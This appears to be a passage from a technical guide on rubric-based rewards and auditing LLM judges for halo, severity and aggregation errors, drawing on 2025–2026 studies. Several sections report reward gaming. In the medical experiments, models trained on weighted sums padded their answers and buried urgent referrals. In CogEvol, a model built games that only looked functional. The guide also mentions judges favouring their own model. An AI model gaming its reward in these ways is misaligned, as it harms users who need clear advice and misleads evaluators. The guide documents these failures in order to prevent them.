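*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two approaches explicit and implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and a formula computes the weighted average. The paper gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

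An implicit mark is therefore an overall judgement by a judge that can see the rubric. The judge could give the warehouse deck a 4 if it noticed that the largest chart distracts from the argument. But the evaluator couldn't tell from the mark alone which criterion had lowered it, and couldn't try different weights without running the judge again.

When Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret and control, but potentially "brittle".

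The rubric still made a large difference when the judge did the combining. In one comparison on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model trained on implicit marks scored 35.9%, while one trained on marks from a judge without a rubric scored 23.9%. Some of that gap came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics, since a model trained on marks from a judge that saw a reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%. A rubric can evidently help by telling the judge what to look for, even if nobody adds up the criteria.

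In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), by contrast, a language model judges only the individual criteria, and a fixed program combines the results using the rubric's rules, including requirements that other scores can't offset. On all four datasets of individually scored answers, this method matched the correct score more often than either direct scoring by the judge or a weighted sum. Qian and colleagues tested only weighting and grouping, so we can infer little about gates from their lack of a consistent gain.

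### The same criteria under different rules

The clearest experiment on this question is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which kept the criteria fixed and varied the aggregation rule used in training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions, each with a rubric of many criteria, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on more general criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

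When the reward was a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to write answers about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral in text that could distract the user from seeking care.

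The incentive was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the model's answers and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Mentioning one more rubric item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When components are summed, a model can therefore leave out the advice, mention one extra item and still score several points higher.

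Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of it:

group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

reward = (W₁ × group 1 + W₂ × group 2 + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Each q is 1 if the answer meets a criterion, or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. Each W is the sum of the weights in a group, ignoring minus signs. One example, about a car accident, divides 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups. Under a sum, an answer that misses a 10-point criterion would lose 10/233, or 4%, of the total. With grouping, if that criterion belongs to the 59-point group on recognising an emergency, the answer loses 59/233, or 25%.

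The formula also makes it more worthwhile for the model to finish a nearly complete group than to collect easy points from several. If the model has a 50% chance of meeting each of two criteria in a group of three, learning to meet the third raises the group's expected score by 0.25. If those chances are 90%, it raises the score by 0.81.

In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, such as a statement that the answer fails if it delays urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict on the whole description, without multiplying anything.

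| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one implicit mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
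| ProRubric with everything in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

Every alternative to the sum did better on both measures. Changing the weights didn't help. Appropriateness was 25.3 when the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed or penalised some unhelpful ones. Length doesn't explain the fall either, since a lower length limit made the answers 42% shorter but appropriateness reached only 27.1.

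The table gives only limited support for gates, because an implicit mark and the version with partial credit both did as well as ProRubric. In both alternatives, the judge never scores a criterion separately and adds it to the rest. The last row also shows the drawback of ties. With everything in one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that the training procedure compared had the same reward for every answer, and coverage was lower.

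None of the rules restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so a model can raise its score by writing more. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 for appropriateness before training, 29.5 after training with the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. The untrained models' scores are partly due to caution, since their short answers miss most of what the coverage criteria require. An LLM judge produced all these scores, though in a separate check it agreed with doctors nearly as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

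The collapse didn't happen in every domain. The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing, and asked two judges to compare the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model. In writing, one judge preferred the trained model in every pair with a clear winner, and the other did so in 98.6% of them. On a general measure of appropriateness, the sum raised the writing score by 16 points and ProRubric raised it by 24. The reason for the difference is unclear.

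A sum also did slightly better than ProRubric on ResearchQA, a set of research questions that call for broad coverage. With the smaller model, the sum scored 62.9 against ProRubric's 61.1, because ProRubric's answers tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out minor ones. As in the market survey, each extra item has some value.

### How length changes the result

A second comparison comes from KMed-31B, a medical language model that the Korean internet company NAVER introduced in November 2026. During one stage of training, its developers trained one version with explicit aggregation and another with implicit aggregation, for 200 steps each, and tested both on two sets of health conversations.

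| Test | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit, adjusted for length | Implicit, adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 | 44.6 | 53.5 |

Explicit aggregation did better than implicit aggregation on the raw scores but much worse after the adjustment. Its answers met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, against 72.9% with implicit aggregation, but they were about twice as long. A likely reason is that an overall mark stops rising once additions no longer improve the judge's opinion of the answer, while a sum rises with each criterion met.

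On HealthBench Hard, the adjustment deducts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. The two sets of scores imply that answers averaged about 8,700 characters with explicit aggregation and 4,400 with implicit. Explicit aggregation would lose its lead at any penalty above about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters, so the reversal doesn't depend on the exact penalty. The developers trained most configurations only once, but a 28-point gap is unlikely to be chance. They chose implicit aggregation for this stage.

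### Criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria make sense only if the answer meets another one. The rubric for the warehouse report gives points for stating the rent and for citing the landlord's offer as its source. If the report gets the rent wrong, the citation is worth much less, but a sum still gives it full credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GEAR that reduces the credit in such cases without removing it entirely.

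Before any scoring, a language model draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. The method then adjusts each criterion's score:

adjusted score = judge's score × (p + (1 − p) × k)

Here p is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and k is the share of credit the dependent criterion keeps if the prerequisite fails. The standard values of k are 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the dependent criterion doesn't apply without the prerequisite. If a criterion has several prerequisites, its score is multiplied by one such factor for each.

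Suppose the judge gives the citation 0.9 and the rent 0.3, and the rent is a strong prerequisite for the citation. The citation's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. The citation would contribute the full 0.9 under a sum and 0 under a hard gate.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning. These are the averages across the three tests:

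| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the sum, which the researchers attribute to lost partial credit when the judge makes mistakes. This seems to conflict with the success of ProRubric's groups. The reason may be that ProRubric's judge gives one verdict on each group as a whole, while hard gates chain separate verdicts, so one mistake can cancel several correct ones.

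The third row is useful for anyone who doesn't want to build a graph. Changing "cites the landlord's offer" to "gives the correct rent and cites the landlord's offer" is simple, and this kind of rewriting achieved about half of GEAR's gain.

GEAR only handles cases where one criterion requires another. It can't represent alternatives, such as a report that may justify the warehouse with either faster deliveries or lower costs, and it can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. Lv and colleagues had people check 180 links in its graphs and found 91.7% valid, but they didn't measure how many links were missing.

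### Choosing a rule for decks

Most of this training evidence comes from medical answers, and none of these experiments trained a slide model on the same criteria under different rules for combining them. The results may differ for decks, because a slide limit leaves less room for padding and a failure such as a blank slide is much easier to detect than a referral buried in a medical answer.

The closest case is *CogEvol*, whose models make interactive teaching pages as well as slides. The reward for slides is a sum, with 60% from a judge that looks at the rendered slide and 40% from layout rules. For interactive pages, the model had learned under an earlier reward to make games that looked convincing but didn't work. The developers then added a program that tests the controls, along with a gate for pages that fail. Scores on games rose from 18.8 to 57.6, and the share of pages that human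 testers found unusable fell from 25% to 10%. The developers added the test and the gate together, so the improvement can't be credited to the gate alone.

A cautious arrangement for the warehouse decks would use gates only for faults that make a deck unusable and that a program can detect reliably, such as a file that doesn't open or a slide that doesn't render. Content and design can stay in a weighted sum, with dependent criteria rewritten to include the conditions they depend on. The company should record, separately from the totals, how many decks fail each gate, and have someone look at a sample of the failures. If the operations director would happily have used several of those decks, the threshold is too strict.

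## Checking that the judge scores the components separately

Suppose a designer restyles a plain deck without changing a word or a figure. The LLM judge raises the deck's design score from 4 to 9, which is fair, but it also raises the content score from 6 to 7.5, which should have stayed the same. This is called a halo effect, because the slides' better appearance has raised the score for their facts and argument.

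Halo also changes the effective weights. Suppose content has a weight of 50% and design 30%. If the restyling raises the design score by 5 points, it should add 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points to the total. If halo also raises the content score by 1.5 points, the total rises by 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Each design point then counts for 0.45 instead of 0.3, and anyone reading the component scores would think the new template had improved the content.

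### Why high correlations don't prove halo

The easiest check is to score many decks and see how strongly the component scores correlate. A high correlation is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the judge is failing to score the components separately. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports scores on five criteria for 210 attempts at consulting tasks. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, which suggests two or three underlying qualities instead of five, but each criterion still contributed something distinct to the decision to accept or reject the work.

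Agreement with people on each component doesn't show that a judge scores the components separately either. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used 140 English essays, nearly all by learners, that 80 trained raters had marked overall and on ten aspects. When language models were asked only for an overall mark, that mark correlated strongly with people's scores for single aspects, such as logic or complexity. A judge that never assessed the aspects could therefore seem to score them well.

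They instead look at the strengths and weaknesses within each essay. Suppose people give a deck 5 for content and 9 for design. The deck's average is 7, so content is 2 points below it and design 2 points above. A judge that gives 7 and 7.5 gets the overall level about right but misses nearly all of the four-point difference between them. Some components, such as rendering, may score high on every deck, so the evaluator should first subtract each component's average across the decks. Otherwise a judge could do well by always giving rendering the highest mark.

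On this test, the three language models that Bannò and colleagues tried tended to be better than a single human rater at finding an essay's relative weaknesses, but worse at finding its relative strengths. The models' scores evidently contained some information about the separate aspects.

### Residuals and edits

A more direct statistical test looks at what remains of a judge's scores after allowing for the quality of each deck. It needs several judges who have scored the same decks. A simple version predicts each score like this:

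expected score = deck's average over all judges and components + judge's usual difference + component's usual difference

The residual is the actual score minus the expected one. Say a deck averages 6.5, and one judge usually scores 0.5 lower than the others. Content scores are usually 0.2 above average and design scores 0.2 below, so the judge's expected scores are 6.2 for content and 5.8 for design. If the judge gives 7.4 and 7.1, the residuals are 1.2 and 1.3. One deck is weak evidence, but if this judge's two residuals rise and fall together over fifty decks, both scores may reflect an impression that the other judges don't share.

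The test can miss halo that every judge shares. If a polished template leads all the judges to score a deck higher, the deck's average rises too, and the residuals hardly change. The test can also find halo where there is none, because two components can have correlated residuals when they measure related things, as when a rubric scores design from both the code and a screenshot.

Editing a deck, as in the test for overlapping components, avoids both problems, because the evaluator knows what has changed. The results for one judge might look like this:

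| Edit | Change in content | Change in design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, scored a second time | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| New template, same words and figures | +1.5 | +5.0 |
| Wrong figure for the rent, same layout | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The first row shows how much the scores vary by chance. In the second, the content score rises 30% as much as the design score, far more than chance would explain. The third row shows a different fault, because the content score barely falls when a figure the board needs is wrong. A judge that gave every deck 7 on every component would show no halo, so an audit has to include edits that should change a score as well as edits that shouldn't.

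*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges with both kinds of edit. The judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others made a claim broader or more certain, and human annotators confirmed that these changed the right verdict. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it would rarely react to style edits. At that setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

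The judges were about 12 percentage points better at detecting when a claim had been made broader than when it had been made more certain. In the warehouse report, such a judge would be more likely to detect a change from "deliveries in the north may speed up" to "deliveries everywhere may speed up" than a change from "may" to "will".

An edit also has to change only one aspect. Shrinking all the text to 11 pixels makes the facts harder to read, so a slightly lower content score might be reasonable. *VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025) describes a more systematic way to make such edits. A program damaged the layout, text or style of 234 slides in graded steps, and five OpenAI models scored samples of the results. An evaluator can test for halo the same way, by damaging the style in steps and checking whether the content score falls.

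Judges agreed least about damaged text. Even the two most similar models, versions of GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning, had a rank correlation of only about 0.55 on text, while the two least similar reached 0.78 on layout. The models were barely better than chance at putting shuffled slides back in order, although newer models may do better. A judge that can't follow the order of the slides has to base its coherence score mostly on its general impression.

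### Schematic adherence

Researchers have suspected for some time that LLM judges show a halo effect. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) describes 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one aspect of a text, and reports that language models' scores for different aspects correlated more strongly than people's scores did. The comparison with people is more informative than a high correlation alone.

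*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same call. The rank correlations between criteria were often above 0.93. Real differences in quality may explain part of this, but they are unlikely to make five criteria nearly interchangeable.

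The researchers also measured how far the overall verdict follows from the component scores, which they call schematic adherence. They fit a formula that predicts the verdict:

predicted verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style

adherence = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average verdict)

If the verdicts have a variance of 2.0 and the prediction errors have a variance of 0.5, adherence is 75% and the unexplained share is 25%. A second formula adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge gives style more weight when an answer is correct. Adherence is the higher of the two percentages, so no choice of weights for the five criteria would explain more of the verdict.

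| Judge | Unexplained share of the verdict |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 87–90% |

This isn't visible in the benchmark's published rankings, because the components explained almost all of the variation in the overall ratings after Feuer and colleagues converted the scores to Elo.

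A judge with a severe halo can score perfectly on schematic adherence. If the judge gives all six components the same score based on one overall impression, those scores predict the verdict exactly. The evaluator therefore has to check both adherence and the separation between components.

Low adherence isn't always a fault either. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained share as implicit bias, but that share also includes random noise and any real quality that the rubric omits. The operations director who gave 4 to a deck with component scores of 9, 7 and 6 might have low adherence for a good reason. Low adherence becomes a problem when the evaluator presents the verdict as a summary of the components, or uses implicit aggregation and assumes that the judge follows the rubric's weights. A total computed by a fixed formula has 100%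 adherence by construction.

Newer models have replaced all four of these judges. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on 1,600 news summaries, scoring each of four criteria in a separate call. Experts and crowd workers had already rated the summaries. The experts had distinguished between the criteria, while the crowd workers had treated them as almost interchangeable. Both models were closer to the experts, although neither grouped the criteria quite as the experts did.

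The researchers also used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. For each criterion, they picked out the features that were more often active for good summaries or for bad ones. They did this separately on two halves of the data to see how much the selection depended on the sample. For the same criterion, the two sets of features had an average overlap of 0.86 in Gemma 3 and 0.83 in Qwen 3.5. For different criteria, the overlap was only 0.62 in Gemma 3 and 0.40 in Qwen 3.5, so the models were at least partly responding to the criterion in the prompt.

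A component can also look separate because the judge measures it badly. On fluency, both models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. The models' rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the dataset was in lower case, which may have lowered the marks for fluent writing. Fluency scores this inaccurate would correlate weakly with coherence, but that wouldn't show careful judging. When Haldar and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the models' internal features, it agreed with the experts on fluency clearly more often than chance would predict.

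### An audit with twelve judges

The most thorough test of LLM judges as markers is Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). It covers 12 judges from four providers and 2,377 essays, of which 977 are Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam and 1,400 are English. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

LLM judges' scores for the five components of the Portuguese essays had residual correlations of 0.15 to 0.49, with an average of 0.26. Sunkavalli compared these with trained people's scores for several traits of the English essays. The people's scores had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, or 0.15 overall. The judges' average was higher by slightly more than the study's threshold of 0.10, which suggested that LLM judges had more halo than trained people.

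The judges and the people had scored different essays with different rubrics, which weakened the comparison. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays as the people, on the same traits, and calculated everyone's residuals together.

| English essays | Judges' median | Judges' range | Two trained people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

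This reversed the result, and no judge had more halo than the worse of the two people. The people's essay scores hadn't changed, but their halo figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 because the calculation now included the judges. An evaluator therefore can't use another study's threshold for acceptable halo. The second comparison wasn't pre-registered, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

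### Severity and version changes

The largest effect the audit found was in severity, meaning how harshly a judge marks in general. On a scale of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B gave the Portuguese essays an average of 30 points more than the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 189 points fewer, a difference of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

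A judge's severity matters less when one judge ranks documents than when the score itself decides something, such as whether a document passes. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when the human reference would have passed them. Sunkavalli corrected this by comparing the judge's scores with human marks on 100 essays and subtracting the average difference. Wrongful failures fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

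Subtracting a constant also works poorly if the judge's severity depends on quality. On some of the English sets, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. If a judge is harsh only about design, the evaluator has to correct the design score separately, or every deck will seem to have a design problem.

Judges differ in severity on yes-or-no criteria too. *Autorubric* compares Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges of research reports by three systems, each checked against the same 931 criteria. The two judges disagreed on 600 of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts. In 452 of those, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet. Gemini's pass rate was therefore about 11 percentage points higher.

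A new version of a judge can score very differently from the old one. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. If the bicycle-parts company updated its judge between two batches of decks, its scores could fall by 13% even if the decks were just as good.

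Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces random variation but doesn't correct for how harsh or lenient the judge is. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

### One call or many

When a judge scores every component in one call, the first score is already in its context when it produces the second. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that each added dimension gives criteria more ways to interfere with one another. A rubric with 54 criteria has 1,431 pairs that might interfere.

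Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score each component of 125 of the Portuguese essays in a separate call. This cut the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Some halo remained, perhaps because a judge marking one component still sees the whole essay. For a deck, the evaluator could go further and give the content judge only the text and the data behind the charts.

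Separate calls may not make the judge more accurate, however. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three judges on nine sets of texts with human labels, once with a call for each criterion and once with a call for the whole rubric. This gave 27 comparisons of accuracy:

| Result | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Whole rubric clearly better | 2 |
| Separate calls clearly better | 2 |
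| Difference within five points | 16 |
| Inconclusive | 7 |

The whole-rubric call was clearly more accurate in two comparisons, by about 6 points each, both on a set of learner essays on which all three judges did poorly. Although the two methods had similar accuracy overall, they gave different verdicts in 12% to 24% of cases, depending on the judge, while repeating the whole-rubric call changed only 7% to 14%. Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy and not halo, so their results don't contradict Sunkavalli's. An evaluator who wants only an accurate total may therefore gain little from separate calls, but one who publishes component scores has more reason to use them.

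Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring one criterion at a time. The raw scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. An evaluator shouldn't mix scores from the two methods in one table, even if both use the same judge and rubric.

Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls for Rao and Callison-Burch's three judges, but most of their texts were short. The difference can be much larger for a long report, because each separate call includes the full text. If a report has 6,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and each of 54 criteria has 50, separate calls use about 327,000 input tokens, compared with 8,700 for one whole-rubric call.

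| Method | Input tokens |
| --- | --- |
| One call for the whole rubric | 8,700 |
| One call for each of five components | 32,700 |
| One call for each criterion | 326,700 |

One call per component is a sensible compromise because it scores content and design separately and uses about a tenth of the input that 54 separate calls would need. Discounts for repeated text can reduce the difference in cost. Criteria within the same component could still affect one another's scores.

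### Reversing the scale

The numbers on a scale can also affect a judge, regardless of what they stand for. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of each quality level but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same assessment with either numbering.

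Some disagreement is likely even without the reversal, so the researchers also ran the original scale twice:

scale-direction effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

When Gemma 4 31B scored news summaries, it gave the same score in 97.7% of cases on a normal rerun but only 80.8% after the reversal, an effect of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4's agreement after the reversal was similar, at 81.9%, but its agreement on a normal rerun was only 86.2%, so the effect was about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the effect was above zero in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs and above 2 points in 30.

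The effect also varied between components. For six of the seven judges on the news summaries, it was largest for coherence or relevance and smallest for consistency with the source. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge can check consistency against the source article but has to form its own standard for coherence. They treat this as a hypothesis, since some of their other results don't fit it. If it holds for decks, the score for narrative flow will be less reliable than the score for correct figures.

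Averaging the normal and reversed scores raised their rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, though usually by 0.02 or less. It also doubles the number of calls, so many evaluators will find the reversal more useful as an occasional check.

### Auditing a judge before publishing its scores

The company could audit its judge in a few days:

1. Record the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and which components it scores in each call.
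2. Have people score 30 to 100 decks on each component, without seeing the judge's scores. Include weak decks as well as good ones.
3. Run the judge on the same decks twice. The difference between the runs shows how much the scores vary by chance.
4. Compare the judge's average with people's average for each component, and correct for severity if the scores will have a pass mark. Check weak and strong decks separately.
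5. Compare the strengths and weaknesses that the judge and the people find within each deck. If several judges have scored the decks, correlate the residuals too.
6. Make two edited copies of about 20 decks, one with a new template and one with wrong figures. Have someone confirm that each edit changed only what it should. If the change in a score typically varies by 0.8 points from deck to deck, the average over 20 decks has a standard error of about 0.18, so a leak of half a point will stand out.
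7. If the new template raises the content score, try separate calls, then try hiding the design from the content judge. Repeat the edits each time.
8. Reverse the scale for any component that the judge scores with a number, and compare the result with the normal rerun.
9. Keep at least 20 of the decks as a fixed set, and score them with both versions whenever the judge changes. Use closer to 100 if small shifts matter.

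If an edit that should affect only one component still moves two scores in the same direction, the company should publish those components as a single score. None of these steps would reveal whether the judge favours decks from its own model, so the company should also check for that when it compares AI systems.

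## When the total and people's overall judgement disagree

Even if a judge scores every component separately and consistently, its totals can put slide decks in an order that people reject. Chen and colleagues tested this for PresentBench, which checks decks against their source material with yes-or-no criteria. On 24 of its 238 tasks, they had people rank five systems' decks by overall quality. The systems were Google's NotebookLM, the commercial products Gamma, Doubao and Qwen, and the open-source PPTAgent. For each task, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between people's ranking and the ranking by total score, then averaged the 24 correlations.

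With five decks, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

If the total puts people's third choice first and keeps the rest in order, the correlation is 0.7. If it puts their fourth choice first, the correlation is 0.4.

| Compared with people's rankings | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| PresentBench total | 0.532 |
| PPTEval total | 0.303 |
| LLM judge ranking the five whole decks | 0.258 |
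| Other people's rankings | 0.664 |

PresentBench's total came much closer to people's rankings than PPTEval's average of three broad marks did. The LLM judge that ranked whole decks was furthest from people's rankings, so its overall judgement would be a poor substitute for a person's.

A good total's correlation with a person's ranking could exceed 0.664, which Chen and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Suppose each person's ranking combines a shared opinion with independent noise, and two people's rankings correlate at 0.664. A perfect measure of the shared opinion would then correlate with each person's ranking at √0.664 ≈ 0.81.

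### Agreement improves without fidelity

The researchers also recalculated the total with some of its five components left out:

| Components in the total | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| All five | 0.532 |
| All except fidelity | 0.673 |
| All except correctness | 0.554 |
| All except fundamentals | 0.490 |
| All except completeness | 0.477 |
| All except visual design | 0.453 |
| Fundamentals and visual design only | 0.629 |
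| Completeness, correctness and fidelity only | 0.319 |

The labels of the last two rows appear to be swapped in the paper. The row labelled "Material-Dependent Only" has tick marks for fundamentals and visual design, the two components that don't depend on the source material. The table above follows the tick marks, which also fit the paper's discussion of the results.

The smaller differences may be chance. For random rankings of five decks, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.1. The error is probably smaller when comparing two versions of the total on the same decks, but a change from 0.532 to 0.554 is still weak evidence of a real difference. The rise to 0.673 when fidelity is left out of the total is harder to attribute to chance.

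Chen and colleagues think the raters didn't check the facts. People typically ranked five decks in about three minutes. The task based on a computing textbook requires at least 21 slides, so five decks would contain at least 105, leaving a rater less than two seconds for each. In one of the paper's examples, a slide gives the number of language models evaluated in a study as 21, when the source lists 19. A rater would probably miss that error in two seconds but would notice a cluttered layout.

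The fidelity score may instead be a poor measure of accuracy. A slide fails if even one detail can't be traced to the textbook, so a trivial discrepancy, or a correct explanation that the textbook doesn't contain, lowers the score as much as an invented result.

### How saying less can raise fidelity

The component scores, averaged over all 238 tasks, show where fidelity makes a difference. They also cover three systems that weren't in the human study. The last column is the average of the first four components.

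| System | Fundamentals | Visual design | Completeness | Correctness | Fidelity | Total | Total without fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NotebookLM | 81.0 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 56.0 | 45.1 | 62.5 | 66.9 |
| Manus 1.6 | 80.1 | 53.7 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Tiangong | 77.7 | 47.2 | 68.8 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 54.7 | 59.9 |
| Zhipu | 73.3 | 40.6 | 63.0 | 47.1 | 44.1 | 53.6 | 56.0 |
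| PPTAgent | 79.8 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 37.9 | 28.8 | 50.2 | 55.6 |
| Gamma | 66.9 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 47.9 |
| Doubao | 71.8 | 40.7 | 58.2 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 48.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen | 53.1 | 21.9 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 44.6 | 35.9 | 33.7 |

Gamma has the highest fidelity score and the second-lowest score for visual design. It finishes just ahead of Doubao when the total includes fidelity, but Doubao leads by 51.4 to 47.9 when fidelity is left out. People who judged mainly by appearance would probably prefer Doubao's decks too, which would help explain why the total agrees better with people's overall judgement without fidelity.

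A system can get a high fidelity score by putting less on each slide. Suppose every claim has a 90% chance of matching the source, and a slide passes only if all its claims match. A slide with three claims then passes 73% of the time (0.9³), and one with eight passes 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Charts make failure more likely, because every point on a line chart has to match the original.

Qwen's scores fit this explanation. Its completeness score is less than half of NotebookLM's, but their fidelity scores are almost the same. Gamma has the second-lowest completeness score but the second-highest correctness score. A deck must include the right facts to score well on correctness, so Gamma's fidelity score probably reflects some real accuracy too.

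Leaving fidelity out of the total can't show whether people judged mostly by appearance or the fidelity score is inaccurate. Among the five systems in the human study, the fidelity and visual design rankings have a correlation of −0.2. If people judged mostly by appearance, even a perfectly accurate fidelity score would therefore pull the total away from their rankings. An inaccurate score could have the same effect.

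To settle the disagreement, people with the source and plenty of time could check a sample of slides from each system and compare their findings with the judge's. If the judge is often wrong, or fails slides for details no reader would mind, the fidelity score needs revision.

If the fidelity score proves accurate, new raters could rank the decks, read a list of the confirmed errors in each one, and rank them again. If they moved the more accurate decks up, the original raters had probably missed errors that mattered to them. If the order stayed the same, the new raters knew about the errors and cared more about something else, so the total gives fidelity too much weight for predicting their preferences. The lists should cover every deck and use neutral wording, or raters may feel expected to change their rankings.

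A company might keep fidelity in the total despite the last result, because an error can cost the company money even if readers don't mind it.

### Six causes and their tests

The same approach works for other disagreements between totals and overall judgements. There are six common causes, and several can apply at once.

| Cause | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The rubric lacks a component | Collect people's reasons where the disagreement is largest. Score the most common complaint on every deck and see whether it helps to predict other overall judgements. |
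| The weights are wrong | Fit new weights to people's judgements and see whether they agree better on decks that weren't used for the fit. |
| A sum hides a fatal flaw | List the decks with high totals and low overall marks. Check whether most of them fail the same criterion. |
| The judge scores a component badly | Have people score that component carefully, and use their scores in place of the judge's. |
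| People skipped something slow to check | Give them the source and more time, or show them the confirmed errors, and ask for a second verdict. |
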